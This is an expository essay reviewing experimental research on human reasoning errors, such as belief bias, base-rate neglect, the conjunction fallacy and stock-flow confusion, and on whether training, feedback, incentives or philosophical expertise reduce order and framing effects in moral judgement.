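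Teaching people a method looks more promising than telling them to be logical. Crane describes an experiment by Prowse-Turner and Thompson (2009) in which a short session taught people to draw diagrams of syllogisms. After training on five practice problems, they did better on a later set of 16. Another experiment, by Linden Ball, found that both practice and feedback improved performance on syllogisms, but its analysis didn't separate better reasoning from a changed threshold for accepting a conclusion as valid.

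Changing the task can also help. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, showed people two syllogisms side by side and asked which one was valid. A general reluctance to accept arguments can't affect this choice, because people have to pick one. The first two experiments found no belief bias. Crane explains that believability couldn't guide people there, since each person saw only believable conclusions or only unbelievable ones. Differences in accuracy appeared in later versions where the same people saw both kinds. Those versions are a better guide to how people judge real disputes, where they usually find one side more believable from the start.

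Group discussion seems to help least with invalid arguments, where belief bias is worst. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso had Argentinian undergraduates judge syllogisms alone or in groups. In their first study, with 239 students, groups did better than individuals overall but showed no significant advantage on invalid arguments. If most members of a group find a conclusion plausible, they may never come up with a counterexample.

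### Illusory inferences

Belief plays no part in the next kind of error, which concerns a hand of playing cards. Exactly one of these two statements is true:

- If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
- If there is not a king in the hand, there is an ace.

Most people conclude that there is an ace, because an ace seems to follow whether or not there is a king. Futility Closet's *A Cognitive Illusion* (2016), which quotes the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird on the effect, reports that practically everyone makes this inference when the problem also states that there is a king.

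On the standard logical reading, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. There are four possible kinds of hand.

| Hand | "If king, then ace" | "If no king, then ace" | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and ace | True | True | No |
| King, no ace | False | True | Yes |
| Ace, no king | True | True | No |
| Neither | True | False | Yes |

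Only the two hands without an ace satisfy the condition, so there can't be an ace. A quicker proof starts from the fact that one of the statements must be false. An "if" statement is false only when its consequent is false, and both statements have the consequent "there is an ace", so there is no ace.

*Illusory inferences* (Johnson-Laird and Savary, 1999) explains the error with the theory of mental models. On this theory, people reason by imagining the situations a statement allows, and to save effort they represent what is true and leave out what is false. In this problem, they imagine a king with an ace, then an ace without a king, and see an ace each time. They forget that when one statement is true, the other has to be false. Three experiments by Johnson-Laird and Savary confirmed that people systematically make inferences of the kind the theory predicts, and ruled out several other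 explanations.

One objection is that people don't use "if" in the standard way. The popular answer is correct on the defective reading that mathematics students come to favour, in which an "if" statement is neither true nor false when its antecedent is false. If there is a king, the second statement has no truth value, so the first must be the true one, and there is an ace. If there is no king, the first statement has no truth value, so the second must be the true one, and again there is an ace.

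Johnson-Laird and Savary reject the defective reading as incoherent because it conflicts with the meaning of "if and only if". The statement "there is an ace if and only if there is a king" is true of a hand with neither card. It should mean the same as two "if" statements, one in each direction, but on the defective reading neither of those has a truth value for that hand. This argument may show that the defective reading is a poor theory of what "if" means, but an ordinary card player could still have understood the puzzle that way. By itself, the king-and-ace problem is therefore weak evidence that people reason badly.

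Puzzles without "if" avoid this difficulty. Newsome and Johnson-Laird (1996), in *An Antidote to Illusory Inferences?*, describe one in which only one of these two statements is true:

- There is a king or an ace in the hand, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace in the hand, or both.

Suppose that exactly one of these two statements about a hand of cards is true: "There is a king or an ace, or both" and "There is a queen or an ace, or both." People judge an ace to be more likely than a king, but an ace is impossible because it would make both statements true. The words "or both" leave little room for another reading. In experiments on similar problems, Johnson-Laird and Savary (1996), in *Illusory Inferences about Probabilities*, found that 88% of intelligent adults chose an impossible outcome as the more probable one on at least one problem. The error rate on any single problem may be lower,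 since the 88% includes people who made the error only once.

A specific instruction appears to work well on some of these illusions. Yang and Johnson-Laird, in *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning*, used problems equivalent to this one about a set of beads, some of them plastic, where again only one statement is true:

- At least one plastic bead isn't red.
- No plastic bead is red.

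Suppose that only one of two statements about a set of beads is true. The first is that some of the plastic beads are not red, and the second is that none of the plastic beads are red. Could all the red beads be made of something other than plastic? The answer is no, although the second statement makes it tempting to say yes. If no plastic beads were red, then some would not be red, and both statements would be true. So the second statement must be false, which means that some plastic beads are red.

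Yang and Johnson-Laird compared illusory problems with control problems, which people can get right without considering what is false. They told participants to work out what happens if the first statement is true and the second false, and then the reverse. With this instruction, the difference between illusory and control problems disappeared. The result is good evidence that people had been failing to consider what is false, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much error remains. If people had scored 20% on the illusory problems and 90% on the controls, the gap would close whether both scores ended at 90% or at 55%.

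*Disjunctive illusory inferences and how to eliminate them* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reports later experiments on statements that contain one "or" inside another. Having people draw additional inferences along the way reduced the illusions. Both remedies guide people through the problem in front of them. They show that people can consider the false cases, but not whether people would keep doing so once the reminders stopped.

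### Arguments in ordinary prose

Few arguments in newspapers, courtrooms or chatbot replies are set out in a tidy logical form. An informal fallacy is an argument whose fault lies in its content or relevance instead of its logical form. One example is dismissing a senator's case against a tax because the senator owns a yacht. Another is arguing that a remedy must work because millions of people use it.

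The correct answers for these arguments are less certain. The senator's yacht has no bearing on whether the tax will raise revenue, but it might matter if he were asking voters to trust his impartiality. A student who memorises a list of fallacies could learn to reject both uses as personal attacks, so a good test of fallacy teaching has to include sound arguments that resemble the unsound ones.

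Larson, Britt and Kurby (2009), in *Improving Students' Evaluation of Informal Arguments*, tested a tutorial on arguments made up of a claim and one reason. College and high-school students had trouble judging whether the reason supported the claim. Explaining the relevant skills improved their evaluation overall, but they learned to judge support only when they also received immediate feedback during the training. Feedback alone did little for the bat-and-ball problem, so it may have helped here by showing students how to apply an explanation they had just read.

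Argument mapping takes more time. A student reads a passage and draws its structure as a diagram, with the main conclusion at the top and lines connecting each claim to the reasons for and against it. The diagram shows steps the author left out, and it separates whether a reason is true from whether it supports the claim.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped the arguments in philosophy passages and received individual feedback every week. On logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the students improved by about 0.7 of a standard deviation more than a comparison group. Each multiple-choice question has one correct option, so students couldn't raise their scores just by becoming more suspicious of arguments. But the study didn't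 assign students to the seminar at random, and those who chose it may have been readier to improve. The seminar also combined mapping with close reading, regular practice and personal feedback, any of which could have produced part of the gain.

### Errors before and after training

Some of the starting figures in the table come from untrained people in other experiments. For example, the 92% and 54% for syllogisms come from the undergraduates in the 1983 study. Cells without a percentage give the direction of the result.

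| Form of argument | Error before training | Training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming the consequent; denying the antecedent | Roughly half accepted, with wide variation | Mathematics beyond the compulsory years | Shift towards a reading of "if" that blocks both fallacies but also makes modus tollens harder to accept |
| Abstract arguments from "if" | Varies by form | University course in formal logic | Lower for students with earlier experience of logic; no improvement for beginners |
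| Selection task with letters and numbers | About 90% | One-semester logic course | No significant change |
| Reasoning about "if" rules | Depends on the content of the rule | Teaching based on permissions and obligations | Lower, both immediately and after a week or two |
| Syllogisms where logic and belief conflict | 92% if invalid but believable; 54% if valid but unbelievable | Detailed instructions on logical necessity | Lower in some experiments, but possibly only because people accepted fewer arguments |
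| Illusory inferences about beads | Higher than on control problems | Instruction to work through both true-and-false cases | No different from control problems |
| Short informal arguments | Students had difficulty | Tutorial with immediate feedback | Lower |
| Passages of argument on the LSAT | Varies by student | 12-week seminar in argument mapping | Scores rose about 0.7 of a standard deviation more than in the comparison group |

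## Which questions about probability stay hard after feedback?

Unlike the premises of a valid argument, which guarantee its conclusion, most evidence only makes a conclusion more or less likely, so a judge has to work out how much the evidence should count.

An investor is considering a project of a kind that succeeds 15% of the time. A test comes out positive for 80% of such projects that will succeed and negative for 80% of those that will fail. The investor's project tests positive. How likely is it to succeed?

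The correct answer is about 41%, but many people say 80% because they ignore the base rate, the 15% of projects that succeed. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. It means giving too little weight to how common something is when interpreting evidence about a single case.

### Two ways to do the sum

A project can get a positive result in two ways. It may be a future success that the test gets right, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, or a future failure that the test gets wrong, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The total probability of a positive result is 0.29, so the chance that a project with a positive result will succeed is 0.12 ÷ 0.29, or about 41%. In general, if p is the base rate and q is the accuracy of the test, the chance is pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). This is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

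The same sum is easier with 1,000 projects.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will succeed | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Will fail | 170 | 680 | 850 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

Of the 290 projects with a positive test, 120 will succeed, which is again 41%. The 80% is the share of successes that test positive (120 out of 150), but the investor needs the share of positive tests that are successes. People who ignore the base rate also misjudge negative tests, giving the project a 20% chance of success when the true figure is 30 out of 710, or about 4%.

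### Two hundred rounds of experience

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested whether experience corrects this error. They gave the problem to 64 undergraduates in California, who knew both the 15% and the 80%. In each of 200 rounds, a computer picked a project at random. The students estimated its chance of success if the test was positive and if it was negative, then saw the test result and whether the project succeeded. In the second hundred rounds, they gave new estimates only every tenth round. The screen listed all the earlier results, and accurate estimates improved the students' chance of winning $25.

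In the first round, 56% of the students answered 80% and 20%, and fewer than 5% got both answers right. Over 200 rounds, the students' average estimate of the chance of success after a positive test fell from 64% to 54%, a little less than half the distance to the correct answer of 41%. So on average they still thought that a project with a positive test would probably succeed, when it would probably fail.

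The average combines very different answers. By the last round, 36% of the students were within ten points of the frequencies they had seen, while 34% were still within ten points of 80% and 20%.

Another 64 students did the same task without knowing the base rate or the accuracy of the test. At first, 45% of them answered 50% to both questions. By the end, their average estimate for a positive test was 46%, closer to the truth than the estimate of the students who knew both figures from the start. The students who began with 80% and 20% account for this difference. Without them, the two groups' final estimates did not differ significantly.

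Esponda and colleagues then varied the feedback with new participants.

| What participants had, besides the outcome of each round | Average estimate for a positive test after 200 rounds (correct answer: 41%) |
|---|---|
| Base rate and accuracy | 54% |
| Neither figure | 46% |
| Both figures, and a message after round one saying their answers were wrong | 43% |
| Both figures, and a running summary of the results | 44% |
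| Neither figure, and a running summary of the results | 41% |

The message worked surprisingly well, given how little accuracy feedback helped with the bat-and-ball problem. One likely reason is that people can't tell from project outcomes alone that they have made a mistake. Someone who gives a project an 80% chance of success and then sees it fail can blame bad luck, because such projects fail one time in five. The error becomes clear only over many rounds. The message gave people a reason to look at the results of those rounds, and they found a better answer there. People who learn that they got the bat-and-ball problem wrong have no such record to consult.

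The running summary also worked, but participants only had to copy a percentage from it. It counted how often each combination of test result and outcome had occurred, and displayed the percentage of projects with a positive test that had succeeded. Even so, 8% of those who knew the base rate and the test's accuracy gave 80% and 20% in both the first and last rounds.

Many people who knew the two figures didn't want much feedback. In another version, participants could stop watching by locking in their answers for all the remaining rounds, although this didn't let them leave early. Half of those who knew the figures stopped within 20 rounds, and only 4% watched all 200. Among those who didn't know the figures, 6% stopped within 20 rounds and 31% watched to the end. Someone who knows both figures and uses them properly needs less evidence, so stopping early was sometimes reasonable. But those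 who had begun by ignoring the base rate also stopped early, and on average they learned less.

Esponda and colleagues also tested whether students could apply what they had learned to a new problem. They first showed the two original groups summaries of the results, until almost everyone gave nearly correct answers. They then changed the base rate to 95% and the test's accuracy to 85%, and this time both groups knew the figures. The correct answers were 99% for a positive test and 77% for a negative one. Students who had known the figures in the first problem gave averages of 85% and 41%. About a quarter of them ignored the new base rate, compared with 47% of the other group. Some students had learned to take base rates into account, but many had learned the answers to the first problem without learning how to calculate them.

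A voting problem produced a similar result. The participant and a computer each vote for a safe option, which pays $6, or a risky one, which has a 40% chance of paying $10 and otherwise pays nothing. The risky option is chosen only if both vote for it. The computer knows whether the risky option will pay, and votes for it only when it will. A participant who votes for the risky option therefore gets $10 when it will pay and $6 when it won't, so this vote never pays less than a vote for the safe one. Many people treat the choice as a gamble and vote for the safe option.

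After each of 99 rounds, participants saw what someone who had voted for one of the options had earned. By the last round, 57% of those who knew the payments and the computer's rule voted correctly, compared with 75% of those who knew neither. When Esponda and colleagues made the description of the same options more complicated, 70% of people who had all the information voted correctly by the end. The complicated description probably helped by making people less sure of their first answer. This explanation may also apply to many other errors.

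### Do people get it right when the stakes are high?

Winning $25 might not be enough to make students think hard. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much larger rewards on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two more for a randomly assigned bonus of either about $1.30 or about $130. The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income, and the researchers took care to convince the students that the money was real.

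One base-rate problem concerns breast cancer. In a group of women, 1% have the disease. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive mammogram to have cancer? Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while about 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So 8 of the roughly 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%.

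Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on the questions across the whole experiment, but they did no better on base-rate problems stated in percentages. About 11% of answers were within five points of the correct one with the small bonus and about 8% with the large one, a difference that could easily be chance. The results rule out an improvement of more than about four percentage points. The 68 economists and students of experimental economics surveyed by Enke and colleagues predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter when the bonus went from small to large.

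The bonus did help with the bat-and-ball problem and a similar question about nurses, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. But even with more than a month's income at stake, about half the answers were wrong, so joking or laziness can't explain most of the failures. Enke and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of problem differ because adding up the prices is enough to rule out 10 cents, while checking the 80% in a base-rate problem requires a different way of looking at the question, which people don't necessarily find by trying harder.

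### Combinations and shared sources

Statistics courses teach people rules that would prevent many of these mistakes, but people also have to notice when a rule applies. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is bright and outspoken and cared about social justice as a student, and asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

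The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination to be more probable than one of its parts. A person can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But about 85% of Stanford doctoral students in decision science ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely, even though all of them had taken advanced courses in probability or statistics. Students without statistical training did about as badly.

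Those rankings covered eight statements about Linda, which made it easy to miss that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman gave a version that made this easier to see to social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and 36% made the error. Statistical training may therefore help people who notice how the statements are related, though not all of them. Some of the errors may also come from how people understand the question. People who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take it to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and on that reading it is reasonable to rank "feminist bank teller" as more likely.

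A second problem, about a health survey, avoids much of this ambiguity. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of men in the survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. About 65% gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only about 25% did. The logic is the same in both versions, but thinking about 100 men makes it easier to see that the older heart patients are only some of the heart patients.

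Another error is correlation neglect, which means treating repeated or overlapping reports as independent when combining evidence. Suppose two advisers each report a positive test for the investor's project. If each ran a separate test, and the tests err independently, the chance of success rises to about 74%. Out of 1,000 projects, 96 successes and 34 failures would pass both tests, and 96 out of 130 is about 74%. But if both advisers are reporting the same test, the second report adds no evidence, and the chance stays at 41%.

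Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) that many participants counted information twice when reports shared it, even though most had the mathematical skill to avoid doing so. Drawing their attention to the overlap, and to the independent pieces of information behind the reports, changed their estimates a great deal. These participants had mostly failed to see what they needed to calculate, rather than been unable to calculate it.

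### A shop filling with people

Some questions about quantities cause similar trouble, although they involve no probability. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 MIT graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes, and asked when the most people were in the store. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that.

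The store held the most people at minute 13, because a store keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave. Only 44% of the students, all of whom had taken calculus, got this right. Another 29% chose minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the largest margin. Only 31% correctly answered that the store held the fewest people at the end. Yet about 95% correctly read off when the most people entered and when the most people left.

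The number of people in the store is a stock, and the arrivals and departures are flows. People often assume that a stock rises and falls with the flow into it. A government that cuts its deficit from $100 billion to $50 billion still adds $50 billion to its debt, but someone making this assumption would conclude that the debt had fallen.

Marking the answers wrong didn't help much at first. Cronin and colleagues gave a similar graph to 32 undergraduates, who had to stay for an hour unless they answered every question correctly sooner. On their first try, 5 of the 32 correctly identified when the most people were in the store. Of the 27 who were wrong, 4 got it right on the second try, so the success rate stayed at about 15%. By the sixth try, 81% of the group had found the answer, and nobody else found it before the hour ran out. Since the graph never changed, some people may have succeeded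 by eliminating wrong answers or by adding up the arrivals and departures minute by minute, so the 81% probably overstates how many came to understand the principle.

The graph probably doesn't explain the students' difficulty. Performance did not reliably improve when Cronin and colleagues presented the figures as a table, as text or as a bar chart. Describing water in a bathtub didn't help either.

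Fischer and Degen, in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, object that all of these versions still show people many numbers. They also argue that someone can find the highest point on a graph without understanding it, so the good scores on the easier questions prove little. In their own experiment, people saw how the number of customers in a store, or a similar quantity, changed over time and had to draw arrivals and departures that would produce the change. With the original format, 16% succeeded. When Fischer and Degen put the questions into words, with few or no numbers, 86% of answers were correct.

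One of the verbal questions described a bath with a leaking plug, where the tap has been running for ten minutes and the water has reached the right level. It asked whether to open the tap further, leave it alone or close it a little. Nearly everyone knew to close it a little. This is good evidence that people understand stocks and flows in a familiar setting, but weaker evidence that they could have solved the original problem, because choosing among three answers about a bath is much easier than drawing two lines on a graph. Accuracy was also lower, at 70%, on a verbal question about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere that included percentages and some technical information.

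In a smaller comparison within the same experiment, 30 people read almost identical minute-by-minute descriptions of arrivals and departures at a store. Of the 15 who read the original text, 40% answered correctly. The other 15 also read that 32 people were in the store at the start, and 80% of them answered correctly. The starting number has no effect on when the store is fullest. People may have done better with it because they were more likely to keep a running total, which gives the right answer even to someone who hasn't grasped the principle.

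### Counts and courses that help

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) that people do badly on base-rate problems largely because of how experimenters present the numbers. They recommended natural frequencies, which are the counts you get by following one group of cases through to the end, as in the table of 1,000 projects. These counts already contain the base rate, so someone who knows that 120 successful projects and 170 failures test positive can ignore the 15% and the 80% and just divide 120 by 290.

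Across 15 problems, participants gave correct solutions 16% of the time when the problems used probabilities and 46% of the time when they used natural frequencies. They had received no training in Bayes' rule and no feedback, so the change of format helped them more than long experience of outcomes helped many of the students in California.

The experiment in Nairobi also compared the two formats. Enke and colleagues found that 11% of answers were about right when problems used percentages, compared with 26% when they used counts and a diagram. The diagram may have caused some of the improvement. Even with counts and the diagram, most answers were wrong, including about two-thirds of those from the group who could win more than a month's income.

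Judges often receive evidence in percentages, so they need to be able to convert them into counts themselves. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested a computer course that taught some people to turn probabilities into natural frequencies and others to put probabilities into Bayes' formula. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems about equally well, but the frequency group improved more at first and retained more of the improvement in later tests. This is much better evidence for training than a gain on reworded questions, because people had to convert the probabilities themselves.

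Statistics teaching can also change how people reason about everyday matters. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems* (1986), Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, by which the average of a large sample is likely to be closer to the true average than that of a small one. For example, if a diner has a superb meal at a restaurant and a worse one the next time, the first may just have been unusually good, because one meal is a small sample. The diner doesn't need to suppose that the cook has left.

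A short lesson on the rule and a set of worked examples each improved people's answers to problems like this. People who studied examples from one area improved just as much in areas the examples hadn't covered. In another experiment, the researchers telephoned students taking a statistics course and asked them about sport, without mentioning the course. Those interviewed near the end of the course gave more statistical answers to some of the questions than those interviewed at the beginning.

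These results are good evidence that people can learn to reason about chance. But they don't show that a statistics course would eliminate base-rate neglect. The law of large numbers concerns how far to trust a sample, and someone can understand it well and still answer 80% to the investor's question. The decision scientists who misjudged Linda had studied far more probability than a short lesson could cover.

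### Is it the question or the wording?

Much of the difficulty with the conjunction fallacy seems to come from the wording. Most people avoid the error when they think about 100 men, without being taught anything new. The evidence on stocks and flows also suggests that wording matters, but less clearly, because the verbal questions that people answered well were also less demanding.

Base-rate neglect depends more on how the question is presented. People do much better with counts than with percentages, yet in both experiments that compared the formats, most people still failed with counts. Some of the improvement comes from having less to calculate, because whoever turned the percentages into counts has already combined the base rate with the accuracy of the test. A person who can solve only the version with counts is still prone to the error when a report gives percentages. Someone else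 can prevent this by rewriting the report with counts, provided they know in advance that the base rate matters. The course by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer suggests that many judges could learn to convert the percentages themselves.

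## Does professional expertise remove bias from moral and legal judgement?

Anyone can check the answer to the investor's question by counting projects, but no count can settle whether it is right to kill one person to save five, or how much a court should award for a broken leg. Philosophers and judges spend their careers on such questions and still disagree. An experimenter can, however, check whether they give equivalent cases the same verdict, as the study of names on résumés did with employers.

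### Finding errors without an answer key

Suppose a magistrate fines a shoplifter £100 after hearing a serious assault case, but would have fined the same shoplifter £200 if the shoplifting case had come first. This is an order effect, a change of verdict caused only by the order of the cases. A framing effect is a change of verdict caused only by the wording of equivalent options, such as "one patient in ten dies" and "nine patients in ten survive".

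People can rarely judge the same case twice with a fresh mind, so experimenters usually split a group at random and give each half a different order or wording. Suppose the wording differs, and 70% of one half convict but 40% of the other half do. Leaving aside chance differences between the halves, the verdict must depend on the wording for at least 30% of people. If the case has one right verdict, each of these people gets it wrong under one of the two wordings. Half of them see that wording, so at least 15% of all verdicts are wrong because of the wording.

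This method can miss errors, since a judge who convicts everybody is consistent. It can also produce a false positive if the difference between the two versions should affect the judgement.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 94% had doctorates and 104 were professors who specialised in ethics.

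Participants judged versions of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in moral philosophy in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Drop resembles Push, except that a lever drops the person onto the track. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

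| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The order mattered most for Switch, whose rating moved by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The midpoint of the scale, 4, meant neither good nor bad. On average, people rated flipping the switch somewhat good if they considered it first, and very slightly bad if they had already considered pushing or dropping someone.

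Order also changed whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%.

These figures combine the two groups. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference between the groups in the size of the order effect, although the study was large enough to detect even a small difference. One analysis showed a slight trend towards smaller effects among philosophers, but this could have been due to chance.

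Specialists in ethics did no better than other philosophers. Among the professors of ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, a shift of 30 points. Among the other philosophers, the shift was 10 points, from 42% to 52%. A fifth of the philosophers claimed expertise on these specific issues, and they also tended to show larger order effects than the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons, so the results don't show that expertise makes people worse. Because these groups were smaller, the researchers were also less likely to detect a modest benefit from expertise.

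### "Saved" and "die"

The same participants then chose between two responses to a disaster, a problem that Tversky and Kahneman made famous in 1981. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. Some participants read that Program A saves 200 people for certain, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described in terms of deaths, so 600 people will die under Program A. Another version, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure.

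This table shows how many people chose the gamble in the first disaster they considered.

| Group | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |

The difference between the two groups' framing effects could easily be due to chance. By the reasoning above, the wording decided the choice for at least about 47% of the philosophers. If one program is better, the wording alone made at least 23% of the philosophers' answers wrong. Some people may think the two programs are equally good, in which case neither choice is an error, but the wording still gives no reason to prefer one.

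One objection is that the two wordings don't mean quite the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on answers to the second disaster people considered as on answers to the first. Instead, people's answers to the second disaster moved towards the usual answers to the wording they had seen first. Philosophers who knew about framing effects would also presumably have realised that the numbers were meant to be exact.

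### Fifteen seconds of reflection

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to a different version or description of the case. They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long as the other participants on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

Reflection changed some judgements. Of the people told to reflect, 39% rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% of those who were not. But reflection did not measurably reduce the effect of order or wording in either group. The instructions came close to a hint, since they invited people to imagine the same changes the experimenters were making. But they did not explain the biases, and a longer or more specific lesson might have worked better.

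Knowing about trolley problems beforehand didn't help either. About three-quarters of the philosophers were familiar with them and the related moral theory, and 62% knew about framing effects. Philosophers who knew the problems showed order effects at least as large as those of philosophers who didn't.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman randomly assigned only one correction, the instructions to reflect. Their comparison of philosophers with other academics was not randomised, so it can't rule out that training reduced bias. People who become philosophers might have been more easily swayed to begin with, and training might have brought them down to the level of other academics. The comparison does show that order and wording still swayed philosophers despite their training, and by about as much as they swayed other academics.

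Philosophers do better on some other tests of reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite two studies. In one, philosophers scored unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. In the other, philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than other groups, including schoolteachers. Being good at finding flaws in arguments may not help someone notice that the previous question has influenced their view.

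### Could the first case teach something?

Changing your mind after seeing another case isn't always an error. Thinking about pushing a man to his death might remind someone that flipping the switch also kills a person. People who saw Push first would then have judged Switch with something relevant in mind that the others hadn't considered.

This objection is weaker once everyone has seen all the cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) used trolley cases and two other kinds of moral problem, and found that order effects were about the same size in philosophers as in two comparison groups. At the end, they asked participants about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping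 the switch, since only the push uses a person's death to stop the boxcar.

In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The experimenters also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck (for example, whether a drunk driver is more to blame if someone happens to die). When both pairs came in the order that favoured seeing a difference between the cases, 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among people with doctorates in philosophy who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

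Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers often choose a principle to justify a judgement they have already made. This habit would be worrying in a judge, because a well-argued verdict would be no more trustworthy than the reaction behind it. But the 2015 study did not reproduce the effect on the doctrine, which 59% of philosophers accepted after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Switch second. That study differed from the original in several ways, and only 66 of its philosophers took the test in conditions close to the original's, too few for a good comparison. For now, the evidence that the order of the cases changes philosophers' principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* lists several other studies in which people approved less of flipping the switch after considering a case like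 Push.

### Personality, point of view and the smell of soap

Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, measured expertise with a validated test of knowledge about the philosophical debate on free will, rather than relying on degrees or self-reports. Even among people with proven expertise, extraversion predicted judgements about freedom and responsibility.

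Extraversion probably causes something closer to random error than the wording of the disaster problem does, since extraverts and introverts lean in different directions.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also describe two studies by Kevin Tobia and colleagues. In one, who performed the action in a story affected philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction. In the other, the smell of a cleaning product influenced both groups by similar amounts, again in opposite directions. Opposite effects are harder to explain than a shared bias, and the first result has not replicated well. In a large study, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found no significant sign of it in either group, and they mention another failed replication.

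### The expertise defence

Many philosophers use their reactions to imaginary cases as evidence for moral theories, so these findings threaten their methods. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes one reply, known as the expertise defence. If most people get a mathematics or physics question wrong, nobody takes this as a reason to doubt mathematicians or physicists. By the same reasoning, unreliable moral judgements among the public needn't count against trained philosophers.

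Rini has also criticised experiments that test the defence with famous cases, because philosophers have usually met these cases before and most other people haven't. A philosopher might recall a conclusion from a seminar, while someone else reacts to a new story. This is a good reason for caution in comparing the two groups, but it doesn't explain why order swayed the philosophers at all, because someone who recalls a settled conclusion should give it in either order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order effects were no smaller among the 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers might still do better with unfamiliar cases.

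Horvath and Wiegmann gave moral philosophers and laypeople five problems, each designed to produce a different bias. In one of the less familiar problems, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers. A man named Carl can make a noise that diverts it, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated whether Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For others, the sentence ended with the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople's ratings but not philosophers'.

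Across the five problems, the manipulations swayed both groups. Philosophers were swayed slightly less on average, but the difference was not significant. The largest effect came from a version of the disease problem. It was the only problem that significantly affected philosophers by the stricter of two statistical standards. By the looser standard, laypeople showed four of the five biases and philosophers showed three.

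An effect that is significant in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, and with five problems, one apparent advantage could easily be luck. Schwitzgebel asked about this in a comment under the article. Wiegmann replied that after a correction for multiple comparisons, the disease result would remain significant but the shark result would not. He still expected the philosophers' advantage on the shark problem to replicate.

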